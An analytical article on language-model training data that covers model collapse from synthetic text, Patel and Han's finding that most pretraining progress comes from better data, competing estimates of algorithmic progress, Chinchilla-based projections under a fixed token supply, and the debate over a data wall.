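This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times if the data accumulates. If each model trains on a random sample of *T* measurements from the growing collection, the error still levels off, at about 2.9 times the original.

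*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) also found that small language models got worse with each generation when synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to it. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, such as the replacement of all earlier data.

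Given the reply, runaway collapse is unlikely, but synthetic text can still do harm because a bounded error can be larger than the error from human text alone. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but after only one generation, mixes with model-written textbooks showed patterns that the theory predicts.

Developers also can't fully control how much synthetic text they use, because the web now contains a lot of it. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that DeepSeek deliberately added none to V3's pretraining data, yet some of the crawled pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-V4* says that DeepSeek filtered out batch-generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, but it doesn't report how much text this removed or how a model trained without the filter would have performed.

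Older crawls, such as those in DCLM-Pool, which ends in 2022, give developers a large reserve of mostly human writing. But to teach a model about later events, developers need newer crawls, in which they have to separate human writing from pages a model may have written.

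## What data trends imply for forecasts of capability

Better training text accounts for much of the recent progress in small models, but there is no comparable public measurement for large ones. If developers stopped finding more text, making models larger would still improve them, but by less and less, and the Chinchilla formula doesn't reliably predict how soon the shortage would matter. Any effect on capability is hard to see so far, because benchmark scores have kept rising while published token counts have stayed at or below about 40 trillion since April 2025.

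### An experiment that separates data from models

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in training compute and "algorithmic progress", which means anything else that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because most of this progress comes from better data.

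In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models to test the claim in the title. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, whose developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

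They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each. To see how scores change with compute, they also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, at least three times each with different random starting points. They used GPT-2's tokenizer for every model and searched for the best model size at each budget.

Loss figures from different corpora aren't comparable, so Patel and Han compared scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that mostly consist of multiple-choice questions. They took a score that the older recipe or corpus reached with a known amount of compute, then found the least compute with which the newer one reached it. The ratio is the compute-efficiency gain:

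| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 times | 1.51 times (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 times | 1.24 times (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both together | about 15 times | 1.57 times (1.49 to 1.65) |

The combined total is calculated from the yearly rate. Patel and Han think the uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than the range suggests, because the learning rate was the only setting they tuned carefully.

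The reported 3.24-fold advantage of data over model recipes is the ratio of their efficiency gains, 12.0 and 3.7. But efficiency gains multiply, so it makes more sense to compare how many times each one halves the compute needed. Better data halved it 3.6 times and better model recipes 1.9 times, so data accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

The gains from the recipe and the corpus also overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed, three times the measured 15-fold reduction, so a forecaster who does this will overestimate progress. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explains 88 percent of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. The remaining 12 percent leaves room for some interaction, and each combination was trained only once.

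### Why the result may not hold for large models

The experiment measures the quality of text, not its quantity. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText is larger than that, so the much larger size of later corpora could hardly help. Corpus size would matter a great deal for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

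The largest Llama 3.1 model also used 3.8 million times as much compute as the largest runs in the experiment. Patel and Han expect selection to matter less at that scale, because a large model has enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with bad. The experiments by Mohri and colleagues, in which unfiltered text eventually beat filtered text, are consistent with this. Many improvements in model design matter more at large scale, because they keep long training runs stable or make large clusters usable, which hardly helps a small model. Both effects would reduce the share of progress that comes from data.

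However, the experiment leaves out some of the newest work on data, including methods for generating synthetic text, examples written by experts and text from new sources. Most of its corpora are selections from the same Common Crawl archive.

The choice of benchmark matters too. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because its patents, legal opinions and code help little with everyday multiple-choice questions. The ranking of the corpora might have been quite different on a programming benchmark.

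### Estimates of overall algorithmic progress

Other researchers have estimated the total gain without separating data from models. Their results range from about 2 to 10 times a year:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) | prediction of two fixed collections of text, 2012–2023 |
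| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | small experiments extrapolated to larger ones, 2012–2023 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times (1 to 50) | combined scores on 38 benchmarks |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times (2 to 50) | the author's best guess, including post-training |

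For a 2024 study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 published results on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. They fitted a scaling law with an added term for the passage of time and found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this progress by training models with and without particular inventions. Together, all the changes they tested on small models gave a 7.9-fold gain over LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so here too the combined gain was about a third of the product.

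They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they got a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla's better split between parameters and tokens contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023.

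The 2025 study puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between its capability *C* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The model scores 50 percent when *C* equals *D*. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI uses the same method on a different scale for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

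To separate algorithms from compute, they estimated how much capability rises with training compute within three families of Llama models:

*C* = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

A higher *b* means a developer gets more capability from the same compute. On average, *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the estimated yearly gain is about sixfold.

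The result depends heavily on *k*, which is hard to measure. Estimating *k* from Llama 2 models alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, while estimating it from Llama 3.1 models alone gives 20 times. Meta trained all the models in each family on about the same number of tokens, so *k* reflects the benefit of a larger model on the same text. The benefit of more compute could be quite different when the number of tokens also grows.

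### Why the estimates disagree

The main reason is that the researchers tested models on different things. If the test is always to predict the same Wikipedia and newspaper articles, better training text counts only if it makes those articles easier to predict. A corpus that greatly improves answers to science questions may hardly change that result. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with different corpora, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. They used published comparisons to estimate the gain from data at up to 3 times, but left it out of their total because it was so uncertain.

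Benchmark scores reflect improvements in training data, but they also rise when training is aimed at the benchmarks, and recent models' scores reflect post-training as well as pretraining. The estimate of 6 times a year is therefore more relevant to finished AI systems but less useful for explaining how pretraining has improved.

Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and looked for the best model size for every combination. Their experiment therefore excludes the two largest gains in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, which came from the move to Transformers and from correcting the split between parameters and tokens. The remaining factor of 2.6 in that reconstruction is close to Patel and Han's 3.7 for model recipes, so the two results conflict much less than they first appear to.

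Part of the apparent progress may come from using more compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the gain from modern Transformers over LSTMs rises by 63 percent a year even without new inventions, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. That gain would rise more slowly if the growth of compute slowed. The gain from adding mixture-of-experts layers to an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

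However, this extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which used models with at most 29 million parameters, and a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the result considerably. The statistical estimates also have problems. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made its estimate far too high or too low.

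Combining two of the results gives a rough estimate of how much data contributes to capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rises by about 0.55 units a year, of which 0.30 would occur even with constant compute. If two thirds of that 0.30 came from better data, as in Patel and Han's experiment, data quality would account for 0.2 units a year, or a little over a third of all progress. This estimate applies a result from tiny pretrained models to leading systems with extensive post-training, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

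### What happens if the amount of text stops growing

Suppose developers can't get more than 33 trillion useful tokens, the amount used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but compute keeps growing. They could then train a conventional model with 10 trillion parameters instead of 1 trillion on the same text. This would take 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times the estimated compute of the largest known run.

The table gives the parameter and data terms of the Chinchilla formula, with DeepMind's original constants and with the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues:

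| | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter term with 1 trillion parameters | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Parameter term with 10 trillion parameters | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Data term with 33 trillion tokens | 0.058 | 0.024 |
| Drop in loss from the larger model | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The original fit attributes more of the loss to limited text than to limited model size already at 1 trillion parameters, whereas the refit does so only above about 2.5 trillion. But both fits predict almost the same benefit from a model ten times as large, because their parameter terms are similar.

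The fits differ most on how much better a developer could do with unlimited text. For the same 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the optimum is 1.7 trillion parameters and about 200 trillion tokens under the original fit, and 4.7 trillion parameters and 70 trillion tokens under the refit. Training on only 33 trillion tokens raises the loss above the optimum by 0.010 under the original fit, but by only 0.001 under the refit.

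An ideal run could match the run on 33 trillion tokens with 82 percent of its compute by the refit, or only 39 percent by the original fit. With another tenfold increase in parameters and no more text, these figures fall to about 31 and 9 percent.

Both fits therefore predict that larger models would still improve for a while, with diminishing gains from extra compute. They don't support a precise date for a slowdown. The refit deserves more confidence, but its data constant is still uncertain, and a forecast based on either fit extrapolates far beyond DeepMind's experiments.

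Predicting capability from loss is even harder, since Llama 3 8B far outperforms GPT-3 on exam questions despite a slightly higher predicted loss. We can infer little about which tasks a model could do from a loss difference of 0.001 or 0.010.

### Flat token counts and rising capability

If capability depended mainly on the number of tokens, progress should have slowed when published counts stopped rising in April 2025.

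Capability growth seems to have sped up before the plateau and continued afterward. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the capability of leading models over time and estimated that the slope changed in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 afterward, or 1.95 times as fast. A separate study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people, also suggests faster progress since 2024.

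Later figures show no slowdown in capability gains. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures for the rescaled Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024.

The date of the change is uncertain. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and the acceleration in the real data fell just short of their twofold threshold. The index also relies heavily on tests of mathematics and reasoning, where recent training methods work particularly well.

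A more basic weakness of the comparison with token counts is that it compares one group's capability with another group's data. Most of the leading models in the index are closed, while the published counts come mainly from Chinese open-weight developers.

### What else could explain the progress

Reinforcement learning is the best-supported explanation for the progress since late 2024. All the models that raised the capability record after October 2024 were reasoning models, which go through this kind of training. Scores for several OpenAI models in the 2025 study show the difference:

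| Model | Reasoning model | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | no | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | no | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 2.09 |
| o1-mini | yes | 2.16 |
| o1 | yes | 2.28 |
| o3 | yes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 2.65 |

The reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5, although it was smaller and came out earlier, and GPT-4.5 came from a large training run. Pretraining still mattered, since GPT-4.5 scored 0.32 units higher than GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pretraining compute.

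Reinforcement learning needs little human text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens. None of these tokens appear in the pretraining count. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning also depended on better data, because a model has to solve some problems before it can be rewarded for success.

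Part of the same gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. Reasoning models write long intermediate answers before giving a final one, and the scores in the table come from settings that allow a lot of this. The effect of the extra compute is hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning, which trains models to use it well.

If the acceleration began in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models, neither of these fully explains it. Better data could have contributed earlier. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also argues that data quality probably explains recent gains better than inventions that need more scale, because capability rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute. The article gives distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, as an example of what data can do. DistilBERT, an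 early case, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the training compute.

Closed developers might also have trained on far more text than they disclose. In May 2025, *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* noted evidence, "or at least rumors", that pretraining was still bringing substantial gains, but it was unclear whether these came from better algorithms, better data or larger runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That spending also covers research and serving customers, so we can't infer from it how many tokens Anthropic used.

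Flat published token counts are therefore weak evidence that capability is flat. They also don't show that text has become unimportant, because reinforcement learning builds on a pretrained model. Compute for reinforcement learning may have grown so quickly only because it started as a small share of training compute. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warns that progress could slow once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as developers have available. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute.

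### The dispute over a data wall

People who expect a "data wall" think progress will slow when developers run out of new human text. Fortune (June 2024) quoted Tamay Besiroglu, a coauthor of Epoch AI's research on the supply of text, as saying, "There is a serious bottleneck here." One forum post about Millidge's essay, *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, predicts that text will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then be slower than people expect.

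Patel and Han's results give this view some support. If better selection from Common Crawl has driven pretraining progress, developers will eventually have little left to gain from improving selection, because the collection is fixed. Progress would then depend on whether synthetic text can replace new human text. Patel and Han didn't test this, but they say they have no particular reason to expect synthetic text to fail.

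Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI in 2030*, a report Google DeepMind commissioned. It expects the largest training runs of 2030 to use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest runs in 2025. It accepts that human-written text may run out before then but argues that data as a whole won't. The report gives a growth rate of 2.7 times a year for language datasets, which is much closer to the 2.6 calculated for leading models since GPT-3 than to the 3.7 in Epoch AI's public table.

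At the Chinchilla ratio, a training run a thousand times larger than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the estimated effective stock of public human text. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to use other data as well. It estimates that images, audio and video could increase the stock tenfold or more, and it expects models to generate much of the rest. Developers can check some kinds of generated data automatically, for example by running tests on generated code.

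The estimate for images and video is particularly uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. According to The Decoder, the study found data to be the most uncertain constraint it examined and expected other media to triple the supply of data. A year later, Epoch AI estimated an increase of ten times or more. Both estimates depend on how many tokens of text an image or a second of video is worth. A model that learns from video also may not get better at writing or mathematics.

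Synthetic data is also limited, because a model can generate text only from what it has already learned, unless it gets new information from a test, a tool or a person. Epoch AI acknowledges this but expects compute to limit progress more than data over the next few years. The evidence since 2025 fits that view better than it fits a sudden halt in progress, though most of it comes from areas such as mathematics and programming, where software can check answers.

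Forecasts that simply extend the capability trend don't account for limits on the supply of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues, for example, project growth of 0.55 units a year, which gives a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. That score would exceed those of the best models of late 2025 by three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They assume that whatever has driven recent progress, including reinforcement learning and better data, will continue to add as much each year.

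### Whether automated research could speed up data work

AI systems might find better training data faster than people can. Patel and Han report an argument by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that much past work on data is easy to automate. A system could propose a filter, train a small model on the filtered data, measure the model's performance and try again. If data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, automating this work could speed up that progress a lot.

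The number of small experiments would hardly be a constraint. In one day, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 92,000 runs at the smallest scale of the DCLM testbed, which takes 26 chip-hours per run. At the largest scale, where models still have just 7 billion parameters, it could complete only about 330 runs.

Researchers cannot easily tell which results will hold for a large model. An automated system that tested filters only on small, short training runs would have rejected the unfiltered text that eventually did best in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues. It could also find filters that raise benchmark scores without improving anything else, the problem Gao described for quality classifiers.

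Gundlach and colleagues see a similar difficulty with model design, since an invention whose benefit grows with scale may look unimportant in a small test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only as far as the available training compute allows. Automating research would then bring a limited gain, and further progress would require more compute. Data work might be less constrained in this way, since a good filter can already help a small model, but its benefits may shrink as models grow.

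Automated researchers could look for new sources of data or create practice problems for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it. The delay would probably be longest for work that software can't simulate or check, because more compute doesn't make people produce records of that work any faster.
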